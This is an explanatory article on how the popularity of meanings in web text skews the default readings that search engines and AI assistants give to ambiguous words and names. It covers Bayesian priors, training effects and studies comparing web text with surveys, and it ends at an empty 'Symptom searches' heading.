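# How web popularity skews what search engines and AI assistants take an ordinary request to mean

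## What a default meaning is and when it counts as skewed

Many words and names have more than one meaning, and people often enter them into a search engine or AI assistant without saying which one they mean. The system then has to assume one. Today's systems learn what to assume largely from text on the web, and how often a meaning appears there can differ a good deal from how often people intend it.

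For example, the Chinese phrase 青青草 means "green grass", but it is also the name of a well-known pornographic app. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found it in the vocabulary of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, among several hundred entries related to pornography, gambling and other junk (*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, 2025). A model's vocabulary is the list of tokens, often words or parts of words, that it uses to read and write text. The software that builds this list merges the character sequences that occur together most often in a sample of text, so a three-character phrase gets its own entry only if it is frequent in that sample. To determine what an obscure phrase referred to, the team's labellers searched Google for the exact string and checked whether at least three of the first five results were pornographic or gambling pages.

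That is good evidence about the web but weak evidence about GPT-4o's answers. The text sampled to build the vocabulary may differ from the text the model learns from, as a reader pointed out in the comments under Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024). GPT-4o also often failed to find any meaning in such phrases. When asked to explain them, it got 43.7% right, compared with 88.0% for normal Chinese tokens. Nobody has shown that it mistakes a question about green grass for one about the app.

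### Three shares

A *reading* is one of the things that an ambiguous word, name or request can refer to, including dictionary senses and namesakes, such as two people called Michael Jordan. Readings can be hard to count. *I don't believe in word senses* describes how a lexicographer sorts a word's uses into clusters. The word is ambiguous if it has two entirely distinct clusters, but is better described as vague if the clusters blend into each other. By this test, a word that can mean either grass or a pornographic app is ambiguous.

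A request is *underspecified* when its wording allows two or more readings. The *default reading* is the one a system adopts when the request gives little or no context, and the *prior* is the probability the system assigns to a reading before it considers the context. How good a default is depends on three quantities.

- *Corpus share* is the fraction of a word's uses in a body of text that carry a given reading. *Can Word Sense Distribution Detect Semantic Changes of Words?* (2023) has a formal counterpart, p(z | w, C): the probability of sense z, given the word w and the corpus C. The C matters. *Adapting predominant and novel sense discovery algorithms for identifying corpus-specific sense differences* (2018) gives the word "lap", which has one sense typical of books and another typical of newspapers.
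- *Intent share* is the fraction of people making a request who have a given reading in mind. It depends on who is asking, and it can change from one month to the next.
- *System share* is the fraction of answers or results in which a system adopts a given reading when someone repeats the request without context.

Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) came close to measuring system share in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*. They studied entity linkers, programs that match a name in a text to the right entry in a reference source such as Wikipedia. They put each ambiguous name into seven sentences that gave no clue to its meaning, so the linker's choice showed its default. One of the sentences ended "This reminded me of m today", where m stands for the name.

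Assistants are harder to score because an answer can list several meanings or ask which one the user wants. Common meanings still have an advantage. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) found that language models asked to define ambiguous words included frequent senses more often than rare ones.

*Skew* is a gap between system share and intent share that arises because the system follows corpus share. Suppose a town called Velmouth gave its name to a horror film, and people type only "Velmouth". The table gives invented figures for the film reading. If the system cannot tell who means the film and who means the town, the fraction of people who get the reading they meant is i × s + (1 − i) × (1 − s), where i is the film's intent share and s is its system share.

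| Situation | Corpus share | Intent share | System share | People who get what they meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write about the film and ask about the film | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| People write about the film but ask about the town; the system follows the text | 90% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Same text, same people; the system follows intent | 90% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| People write and ask about the town; the system favours the film for some other reason | 25% | 25% | 90% | 30% |

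Only the second row counts as skew. In the third row, the text is just as lopsided but does no harm. The default in the fourth row serves people as badly as the one in the second, but it has a different cause, such as a paid promotion, so cleaning up the training text wouldn't fix it.

A system can satisfy more people by always choosing the most commonly intended meaning than by copying intent share exactly. In the first row, always answering with the film would satisfy 90% of people instead of 82%. In the third, always answering with the town would satisfy 75%. The film's system share would then be ten points above its intent share, but this gap isn't skew, because it comes from having a single answer to give and would remain even if the training text mirrored people's intentions perfectly.

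Assuming the popular reading is therefore right whenever popularity in text tracks what people mean. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its results reflect much the same view, with separate categories for dominant, common and minor interpretations of a query. A lopsided corpus is not a sign of trouble in itself. *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?* (Kilgarriff, 2004) presents a mathematical model of sense frequencies, which implies that very uneven distributions are much more usual than even ones, particularly for common words. A default is skewed when popularity in text does not match what people mean. The last column counts every misreading equally, but some are more serious than others. A child who asks about green grass and gets pornography is worse off than an adult who wanted the app and gets a page about lawns.

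No known study has measured all three shares for the same words. Most of the evidence covers one share or the link between two.

### How text and intent come apart

Pornographers publish a great deal because it sells, and they label it with ordinary words. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 414 million captioned images. The images came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. Searches of the collection for "big", "Aunty" or "Mummy" returned pictures from pornographic sites. The search software might have caused those results, so the researchers also counted captions. Of the captions that contained "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34.1% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or the web address. The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun".

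The count is rough because the list of terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses. Treating the results as different readings of "nun" is also loose, because the word has the same dictionary sense in a convent photograph and in a pornographic one, and only the request for a picture is ambiguous. Birhane and colleagues did not measure what people who search for nuns want, but it seems unlikely that one in six wants pornography.

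A sudden event, by contrast, initially changes both what people write online and what they mean when they search. *Dictionary.com's 2025 Word of the Year Is…* (2025) names "67", a number that a song and a run of TikTok videos had turned into schoolchildren's slang with no fixed meaning. Searches for it had risen more than sixfold since June. "Kiss cam" also took on a new meaning after July 16, when the camera at a Coldplay concert caught two executives trying to hide, and the phrase became shorthand for public exposure. A system that chose the most popular meaning that summer was probably choosing the one users intended. The default becomes skewed toward the new meaning later, when people have lost interest but the pages remain, or toward the old one when a model's training text predates the event.

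Guo, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2021), in *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language*, traced one such burst on Twitter. They compared word vectors trained on tweets from April to June 2020 with vectors from tweets written before 2017. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. In the 2020 vectors, "hero" had moved away from "veteran" and "superman" and towards "frontliner" and "covidwarrior". They had collected only tweets with a coronavirus hashtag, so the shift describes how people talked about the pandemic and must overstate the change in Twitter as a whole. The collection is still a fair model of how a burst changes a corpus, by adding a large body of text in which a word has one narrow use. A burst can also shrink quickly, as their collection did, from 35 million tweets in April to 13.4 million in June.

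Provatorova and colleagues say that one entity *overshadows* another when the two share a name and the first is more common in some background corpus, such as the web. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) gives the example of Rome the city, which overshadows *Rome* the television series. Similarly, Michael Jordan the basketball player overshadows Michael Jordan the machine-learning scientist. Without context, the player is a sensible guess, since most people who type the name presumably want him. He may be the wrong guess for students in a machine-learning course, but a system with no information about who is asking cannot detect this.

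Ignoring context that is available is a separate and worse failure. Provatorova's team gave three linkers a sentence that was plainly about the scientist, and they still chose the player. The term *overshadowing* covers this case too, because it means failing on a less popular reading when a more popular one shares its name or context.

Spam has the weakest tie to intent, because spammers write it for search engines and hardly expect anyone to read it. According to an article in Fanatical Futurist (2024), advertisers of Chinese pornography and gambling sites plant their phrases in content farms, and sometimes in legitimate websites, so that search engines will index them. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornographic site, and that site's name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Zhang and colleagues examined a Chinese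 news page in mC4, a multilingual dataset of web text. Most of the page was normal, but the name of a lottery game appeared 67 times, clustered at the top and bottom.

With repetition on that scale, it matters whether one counts uses or pages. Another commenter at Language Log observed that spammers repeat themselves a lot, and in long phrases, so a phrase can dominate a count of uses while appearing on comparatively few pages.

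One of the spam phrases also shows that a company can set a default by hand. 菲律宾申博 is the name of an online gambling brand aimed at Chinese users (菲律宾 means "Philippines"). But 申博 can also be short for applying for a doctorate, and according to Zhang and colleagues, mainstream Chinese internet services redirect the query to "PhD application in Philippines". The system share therefore favors the doctorate, while the corpus share favors the gambling brand. It is unknown whether the redirect comes any closer to users' intent, since some people who type the phrase surely want the gambling brand.

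### How web text reaches an answer

The language model inside an assistant first trains on a large body of text, much of it from the web. Common Crawl alone held about 3.1 billion pages in April 2021, and OpenAI drew on it for GPT-3, an earlier model. During this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers each time to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels which meaning of a word a page uses. Pages about the Velmouth film and pages about the town both influence these adjustments, and the more numerous kind has more influence.

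Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare or score alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people liked. This can change a default, for instance if the raters reward an answer that asks which Velmouth the user means. If the word never comes up, the default may stay the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the spam phrases. They think the phrases were common in the first stage of training but absent from the later ones, so the model has them in its vocabulary but can't explain them. This is still a guess, because they checked it only briefly, on that one news page.

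A search engine uses a *retriever* to select documents for a query. A sparse retriever compares the words of the query with the words of each document. A dense retriever uses a trained model to turn both into vectors and looks for vectors that are close together. Either kind can favour the more popular bearer of a name, and an ordinary test may not reveal this. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of a president and a musician with the same name. Finding the right page for a question about the president proves little, because the retriever might return that page for any question containing the name, so the test also has to include a question about the musician.

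Many assistants, and the AI summaries at the top of search results, combine the two. The retriever fetches pages, and the language model writes an answer from them. Popularity can affect both the choice of pages and the model's own prior. If every retrieved page is about the film, even a model that leans towards the town has little retrieved material for an answer about the town.

### Misreading a request and getting a fact wrong

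A misreading produces an answer about the wrong subject. For example, somebody asks about Michael Jordan, meaning the scientist, and gets a correct account of a basketball career. An answer that named the right scientist but gave him the wrong university would be an ordinary factual error rather than a misreading. One can distinguish the two by checking whether the answer would be true of something else with the same name.

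Some real cases fall in between. In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because Google's AI-generated search summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) describes the summary as the result of "blending" the two men's biographies. Google and the First Nation both apologised, and MacIsaac has since sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

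The summary was about the fiddler, so the system interpreted the request correctly. The confusion over the name arose later, among the source pages. The case also doesn't look like skew. MacIsaac is an award-winning musician and probably the better known of the two, so a system that merely followed popularity would have left the other man out.

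## Why frequency in text becomes the default: the theory

A program that learns from text can treat an ambiguous name as a problem in probability. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For Velmouth, the invented town that shares its name with a horror film, it gives:

> odds of the film, given the request = prior odds of the film × support from the context

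A system that learns only from a text corpus takes the prior odds from how often each meaning appears in it. The support from the context is the probability of the request's other words if the user means the film, divided by their probability if the user means the town.

### A worked example

Suppose passages about the film outnumber passages about the town 9 to 1, and somebody asks about "Velmouth harbour". Suppose also that "harbour" appears in 8% of passages about the town and 2% of passages about the film, so the word favours the town 4 to 1. Out of 1,000 passages, 900 are about the film, and 18 of those mention a harbour. The other 100 are about the town, and 8 of those mention one. The word "harbour" therefore lowers the odds for the film from 9:1 to 9:4, and the system still gives the film a probability of 18/26, or 69%.

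Now suppose that 4 users in 5 mean the town. Out of 1,000 requests, 800 are about the town, and 64 of those mention the harbour. The other 200 are about the film, and 4 of those mention it. The correct probability that a request mentioning the harbour is about the film is therefore 4/68, or about 6%. The system weighted the word "harbour" correctly but still chose the wrong reading because it started from the wrong proportions.

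If the request is just "Velmouth", the context supports neither reading and the film stays at 90%. To make the town the more likely reading, the context has to favour it by more than 9 to 1. If the film outnumbered the town 99 to 1, the context would have to favour the town by more than 99 to 1.

Some evidence for this pattern comes from "may" and "must", which each have a common sense and a rarer one, as in "it may rain" and "you may go". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the openly released Pythia models scored 99% and 98% on the frequent senses and 27% and 19% on the infrequent ones. Performance tracked frequency only when the test sentences lacked helpful context. Frequency seemed to matter less for models trained to fill gaps in a sentence than for those trained to continue it.

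### Correcting the prior

The system's odds are the corpus odds times the support from the context. The right odds are the intent odds times the same support. Dividing one by the other cancels the support and leaves the correction:

> right odds = system's odds × (intent odds ÷ corpus odds)

For Velmouth, the film's intent odds are 1/4 and its corpus odds are 9/1, so the multiplier is 1/36. Multiplying the system's odds of 9/4 by 1/36 gives odds of 1/16, or a probability of 1/17, as before. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the version for any number of categories in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and describe it as already well known.

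The support cancels only if people who ask about the town mention the harbour as often as people who write about it, and the same is true of the film. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this assumption label shift and illustrates it with pneumonia. During an outbreak more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. The analogy suits language fairly well, since people usually have a meaning in mind before they choose their words.

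The correction can still fail. If the film's most famous scene takes place in the harbour, for example, fans might ask about the harbour far more often than reviewers write about it. If 8% of requests about the film mention it, instead of 2%, the right probability for the film is 16/80, or 20%, but the correction still gives 6%. If we assume instead that each wording has the same mix of meanings in both populations, 69% is right and no correction is needed. Lipton and colleagues point out that correcting a classifier from unlabelled data always requires some assumption about what has changed. The multiplier also can't recover a reading that is absent from the text, because its corpus odds are zero.

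Chan and Ng (2006), in *Estimating Class Priors in Domain Adaptation for Word Sense Disambiguation*, applied the correction to real words. The financial sense of "interest" made up 14% of the noun's uses in their sample of the Brown Corpus, a collection of many kinds of American writing, and 56% in their sample of the Wall Street Journal. They trained classifiers on Brown and tested them on the Journal, using 37 nouns whose most common sense differed between the two. Accuracy was 45.8% without the correction. Supplying the Journal's true proportions added 11.6 points, but the classifiers still got more than four uses in ten wrong, so bad priors were only part of the problem. Those proportions also came from newspaper text, which doesn't record what users want.

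Usually nobody knows the true proportions. Saerens and colleagues estimate them by running the classifier on new, unlabelled cases, averaging its probabilities, using the average as the new prior, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. In one simulation, they trained a classifier on two equally common categories and tested it on data where one made up 10% of cases. The procedure estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true figure. For Chan and Ng's nouns, the best estimated proportions added 5.3 points, less than half the gain from using the true ones.

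The procedure needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that cases rated 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident. Requests that contain only "Velmouth" also can't improve its estimate, because each one gets the corpus prior, so their average is the corpus prior too.

### Why next-token training copies the corpus

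So far we have taken the system's prior to be the corpus share. For language models, this follows from the loss that next-token training minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

If "Velmouth is a" continues with "film" 90% of the time and "town" 10% of the time, a model that gives "film" a probability of q has an average loss of −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.47 at q = 0.99 and 0.33 at q = 0.9, and setting the slope of the formula to zero shows that 0.9 is the exact minimum. Training therefore pulls the model towards the corpus proportion, whether its probability for "film" is too high or too low. A model that leans too far towards "film" has almost ruled out "town", so it incurs a large loss when "town" occasionally appears. For this reason, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025)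 describes this loss as a measure of coverage.

The calculation does not account for truth or what readers want. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes high probability as "typical, not correct". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares today's models with n-gram models, an older kind built on counts of short word sequences, because both estimate which words tend to follow which.

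Answers about the film can begin with many different tokens, though. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that the same pressure applies to meanings. If a model gave one meaning too much probability, lowering the probability of every answer with that meaning would reduce its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. Models trained only to predict the next token were well calibrated when they answered directly. Where 70% of the samples agreed, for example, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. The questions were trivia and mathematics problems with one correct answer, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how models divide probability among the meanings of an ambiguous name.

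Real models also don't reach the ideal minimum. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), contexts with many plausible continuations are harder to model than equally frequent contexts with few. Part of the evidence comes from comparing a small model with a larger one from the same family, using the larger model's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports a more systematic departure. As a context becomes vaguer, a model's predictions move towards each token's raw frequency in the training text. The output behaves like Bayes' rule with an exponent on the prior, and the exponent grows as the context becomes less informative. This fits the idea that models rely more on frequency when a request contains little information. But the finding concerns the overall frequency of tokens, not the share of a name's uses that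 have a particular meaning.

### From a majority to a near-certainty

If one reading accounts for 60% of uses in the corpus, a model that reproduced that share would still give the minority reading in four answers out of ten. Two further steps can remove most of those minority answers.

One is the way a system picks from the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most likely option, a reading with a 60% probability is chosen every time. Many systems sample instead, with a setting called temperature that raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 1 the 60% stays at 60%. At T = 0.5 it becomes 69%, and at T = 0.2 it becomes 88%. The system applies this setting to each token, including the opening words of an answer, which soon determine the reading. Once the model has written "Velmouth is a horror film", those words become part of the context, and little of what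 follows is likely to be about the town.

Preference training is the other step. Besides rewarding the answers that raters prefer, developers penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out where this leads if training fully succeeds. With two possible answers, their result amounts to:

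> new odds = old odds × (odds that a rater prefers the answer)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, if the model starts out giving two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer one, it ends up giving that answer 99.9999% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer it, the model ends up giving it 98% of the time.

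Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, because it controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model matches its earlier version. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts its effect. The formula seems to support this second account, since a weaker penalty gives a larger exponent and a more extreme result.

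Neither account implies that preference training always strengthens the popular reading. The exponent applies to what raters prefer, so raters who liked answers about the town could overturn a default learned from the web. Raters may be more likely to reinforce that default, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that were already likely under the original model, even among equally correct ones. Its own experiments, on supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns from example answers), found no built-in bias towards narrowing the range of answers, and some models' answers became too varied.

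In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the narrowing stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety, and the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

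When the variety was lost depended on the training data. The version trained on the reasoning of just two other models lost 62% of its variety during supervised fine-tuning and only 4% during preference training. The version trained on a broader mix lost 38% during fine-tuning and 23% during preference training. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing that part did no harm. The tasks included summaries, code and stories but no ambiguous names, so the figures can't be converted into a change in system share.

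Narrowing can also make it harder for context to override a default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, gave three models questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They then trained copies of each model to favour one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it.

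In terms of Bayes' rule, the training had raised the prior and reduced the support context could give. If the same happens with names, adding "the town, not the film" may help a user less than the arithmetic predicts. However, Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training data about values, while commercial models learn from a mixture of goals.

### Word vectors

Corpus proportions also leave a mark on how a system represents a word. Older language software gave every word a single fixed vector, called a static vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when the word has two senses. They imagined labelling every use by hand, so that each sense got its own vector, v₁ or v₂. If the senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the ordinary vector for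 the word is approximately:

> v ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) × v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) × v₂

The proof assumes a simplified model of writing in which the topic drifts slowly through the text and each topic makes certain words likely. Under this model, a word's vector is in effect an average over the contexts where the word occurs, and the word has its first sense in a fraction f₁/(f₁ + f₂) of those contexts.

To test the formula, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into artificial words with two known senses. They trained vectors for the new words and compared them with the formula's predictions. With ten merged pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

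The vector for Velmouth would be 0.9 times the film's vector plus 0.1 times the town's. If those two vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the combined vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the film's and 0.11 with the town's. The combined vector still includes the town's, but a program that looks for the nearest match will find the film.

Current language models begin with a static vector for each token, then revise it layer by layer using the surrounding tokens. "Velmouth" therefore gets different vectors beside "harbour" and beside "sequel", and the formula no longer describes the result. Arora and colleagues also had to use context to identify a word's sense in a particular passage, applying Bayes' rule to combine each sense's share of the word's uses with its fit to the surrounding text. A model that revises its vectors can do something comparable if the request has other words in it,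 but a bare name provides little context for the revision.

### Ten search results

A search engine can leave out the less common reading even when it shows several results. Suppose that a tenth of the pages matching "Velmouth" are about the town, and that the engine draws ten of them independently. On average, one result will be about the town, but the probability that none will be is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Getting that probability below 5% would take 29 results at the same share, or ten results if the town's share of matching pages were about 26%.

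Actual rankers score pages by a rule, so the same query tends to return the same pages. The 35% is therefore best understood as a rate across many names like Velmouth, not across repeated searches for one name. The scores are not independent either. Pages about the film share vocabulary and link to one another, so whatever raises one page's score is likely to raise the others. In the extreme case, all ten results have the same reading, and the town fills the page for one name in ten, which makes the chance of missing it 90%. If the engine reserves a place for the less common reading, the chance is zero. Clicks add further dependence, because people can click only on what the engine has already shown them.

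The way dense retrievers represent a query can lead them to return results of one kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, observe that most of them turn a query into a single vector, even when the relevant documents fall into separate groups with different interpretations. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), if the training examples for a query are scattered in this way, the vector settles at their average, which may be close to none of them. With nine examples about the film for every one about the town, the average would lie near the film, much as the static word vector does. When Chen and colleagues let a model produce several vectors for each query, retrieval showed a relative improvement of 4% on one dataset and 21% on another. The gains were larger where the target documents differed more from one another.

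### How large the effect is

The theory predicts that, without a correction, more text about the film makes the film a likelier default, but it doesn't predict how much likelier. In the table, the request for "Velmouth harbour" and the ratios of 9 to 1 in text and 4 to 1 in context stay the same, and only what the system does with them changes.

| What the system does | Probability of the film reading |
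|---|---|
| Applies Bayes' rule with the full corpus prior | 69% |
| Gives the prior half weight (an exponent of 0.5) | 43% |
| Always picks the likelier reading | 100% |
| Has had preference training in which 60% of raters favoured the film (β = 0.1) | 99% |
| Has had preference training in which 60% of raters favoured the town (β = 0.1) | 4% |

Outsiders rarely know which row applies to a commercial product, because they usually can't see which pages the developer filtered out, how often the name came up in later training, or how raters judged it. Even the corpus odds are uncertain, because removing duplicate pages may cut one reading much more than the other.

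Evidence from openly released models doesn't settle the question either. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared Pythia's predictions with the words people chose to complete the same text. The two were correlated, but models of every size gave people's answers probabilities that didn't match how often people chose them. The same mismatch may occur with the meanings of an ambiguous name, so a model's proportions there need to be measured too.

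## Measurements of web text against ordinary life and usage

A model's prior starts from how often each meaning of a request appears in text, so it matters how closely text matches the world. Even without spam, the match is loose, because people mostly write down what they think is worth telling.

### What people leave out

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between events and written descriptions of them. They looked up phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned somebody's eyes 18 million times and somebody's spleen 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both.

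Crashes show roughly how large the distortion can be. In 2006, the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contained 1.7 million mentions of a car crash or accident and 0.6 million of a plane crash or accident. That is 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash, or about 18,000 times as many. The ratio is approximate because the text also covers other years, other countries and fiction.

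Whether people write about something depends on how much it matters to them as well as how unusual it is. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out what a reader already expects, such as a man having two legs. But people report unsurprising things they care about, like homes lost in a forest fire, and skip unusual things that don't matter, like a scratch on somebody's arm. Residents of Velmouth, the invented town from earlier, would have little reason to write that the harbour was quiet again, while anyone who saw the horror film might want to describe it. So far more people could have the town in mind than the amount written about it suggests.

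A model trained on such text doesn't always end up with the same distortion. According to *The World of an Octopus* (2021), writers mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. Earlier studies found that small language models amplify this kind of bias. But in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues found that much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, were better at naming an object's typical colour and came closer to human judgments.

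Language models are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at telling possible events from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) attributes this partly to reporting bias. Impossible events rarely appear in text, so models correctly give them a low probability. But people like to discuss unusual events, so these appear often enough to look more ordinary than they are.

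### Image captions

Captions leave out even more than other writing, because the reader can see the picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of images and captions from the web, describe where things are in relation to each other. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

Models trained on such data were poor at judging position, number, negation and the order of events. On average, the openly available ones scored 54 points below people. Unlike the colour problem, this one persisted in larger models and with more data. Kamath and colleagues argue that colours are easier because they carry over from one object to another. A black horse is about the same colour as black shoes, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Scale therefore seems to help much more when the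 missing information can be pieced together from other text than when hardly anybody wrote it down.

What writers leave out depends on what they are trying to do. For one set of photographs, instructions asking for fuller descriptions produced two to three times as much counting and spatial language as the original instructions.

Pornographic captions distort the record in another way, by adding text. Birhane and colleagues found high rates of sexual terms alongside ordinary words such as "Nun". Reporting bias may have contributed to this, although neither they nor Kamath and colleagues tested it. Someone who posts a photograph of a nun they know can caption it with her name, whereas a pornographic site has a strong reason to use the word "nun".

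Kamath and colleagues also show that such keyword counts can be too high. They searched for words associated with each skill, then checked 100 matching captions by hand. Words associated with counting appeared in 8.8% of LAION-2B captions, but only an estimated 1.7% described a number of things visible in the picture. A search for "right of" also finds "right of way".

### Web pages against national surveys

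People describe everyday experiences in many different ways, so it is hard to compare word counts with how often those experiences occur. In *The Web Is Flat*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Rusak and colleagues (2016) instead compared whole web pages with surveys of the American population. They chose 21 topics, seven each about identity (such as religion), experience (such as which phone people own) and opinion (such as whether marijuana should be legal). Each topic had two to six components, such as iPhone and Android, for a total of 74.

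For each topic, a program started with the results of a Google search for the topic's name. It then moved from page to page, following a link 70% of the time and otherwise trying a related search that Google suggested. It kept pages with enough words related to the topic and stopped after keeping 10,000. This produced about 200,000 pages across all topics.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 500 to 600 pages per topic, over 12,000 in total. They noted which components each page discussed or, for opinions, which side it took. The researchers also labelled 20 pages for each of six topics, and their labels agreed well with the workers' (a kappa of 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

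Components that accounted for less than 10% in the surveys appeared online at a median of 6.7 times their survey rate. Those above 60% appeared at 0.66 times their rate, and those in between at 0.9 times. The table shows some examples.

| Component | Survey | Web pages | Web pages ÷ survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 78.4% | 62.0% | 0.8 |
| Atheist | 4.0% | 14.0% | 3.5 |
| Muslim | 0.6% | 9.0% | 15 |
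| Flew with JetBlue | 5.9% | 30.4% | 5.2 |
| Owned an iPhone | 43.0% | 34.0% | 0.8 |
| Owned a BlackBerry | 7.0% | 29.0% | 4.1 |

For identity and experience, the best-fitting line was:

> web share = 0.38 × survey share + 14.3

The share of people and the share of pages are equal at about 23%. By this formula, something true of 5% of people would take up about 16% of the pages, and something true of 80% would take up about 45%. The formula explains only 37% of the variation, so its estimate for any single component is unreliable.

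Survey figures on opinions barely predicted the balance of views on web pages, because the pages tended to split evenly whatever the public thought. For example, only 15% of Americans supported human cloning, but pages for and against it were about equally common.

Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues call the pattern novelty bias, but some of it may have other causes. A page that introduces all the major religions counts towards each of them, which brings their shares closer together even if the writer has no preference for the unusual. American surveys are also an imperfect standard for pages with readers around the world. And some of the percentages measure different things. The study reports that 85% of Americans watch football but that only 26% of the sports pages discussed it. Since one person can watch five sports while a page covers one, these figures could differ even if web pages covered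 each sport in proportion to its audience.

The same caution applies to the best-known example, chest pain. Heart attacks cause 10% of cases, but 53% of the pages mentioned heart attack as a cause. The 53% includes any page that mentions heart attack, even as one of ten possible causes, so it doesn't measure how much chest pain the pages attributed to heart attacks. A medical writer would also be right to mention heart attack however rare it was, because ignoring one can be fatal.

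### What people actually visit

Many web pages have almost no readers, so a count of pages could give a false picture of what people see. To check this, Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues used browser logs for one week in August 2014 from people who had agreed to share them. They dropped pages that nobody had visited and weighted the rest by traffic. The relationship between web and survey shares barely changed, with a difference in slope of 0.04 that chance could easily produce (p = 0.63). However, the test could have missed a moderate difference, because it included only 74 components and visits were recorded to the nearest power of ten.

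This check matters more for default readings than the comparison with surveys. Surveys measure what people are or do, which may differ from what they look up. Somebody with an ordinary headache may never search for it, and people may like reading about unusual things for the same reason others like writing about them. Visits are closer to intent share, and they matched the pages better than the surveys. If that held for ambiguous requests, a default based on web text would suit users better than the 6.7-fold figure suggests. But people can only visit pages that exist, and they often find them through a search engine, so visits aren't an independent measure of what they wanted.

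BlackBerry phones were an exception. They accounted for 29% of the smartphone pages but only 5% after weighting by visits, which was close to the share of people who owned one (7%). The phone had been popular, and its old pages stayed online after most readers had gone, so a default learned from page counts would have been out of date.

Another limitation is that the crawl began with Google results and kept returning to Google's suggestions, so it reached a part of the web that Google had already selected. The results therefore describe something between the web as a whole and what a search engine shows. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the study on Common Crawl.

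### Symptom searches

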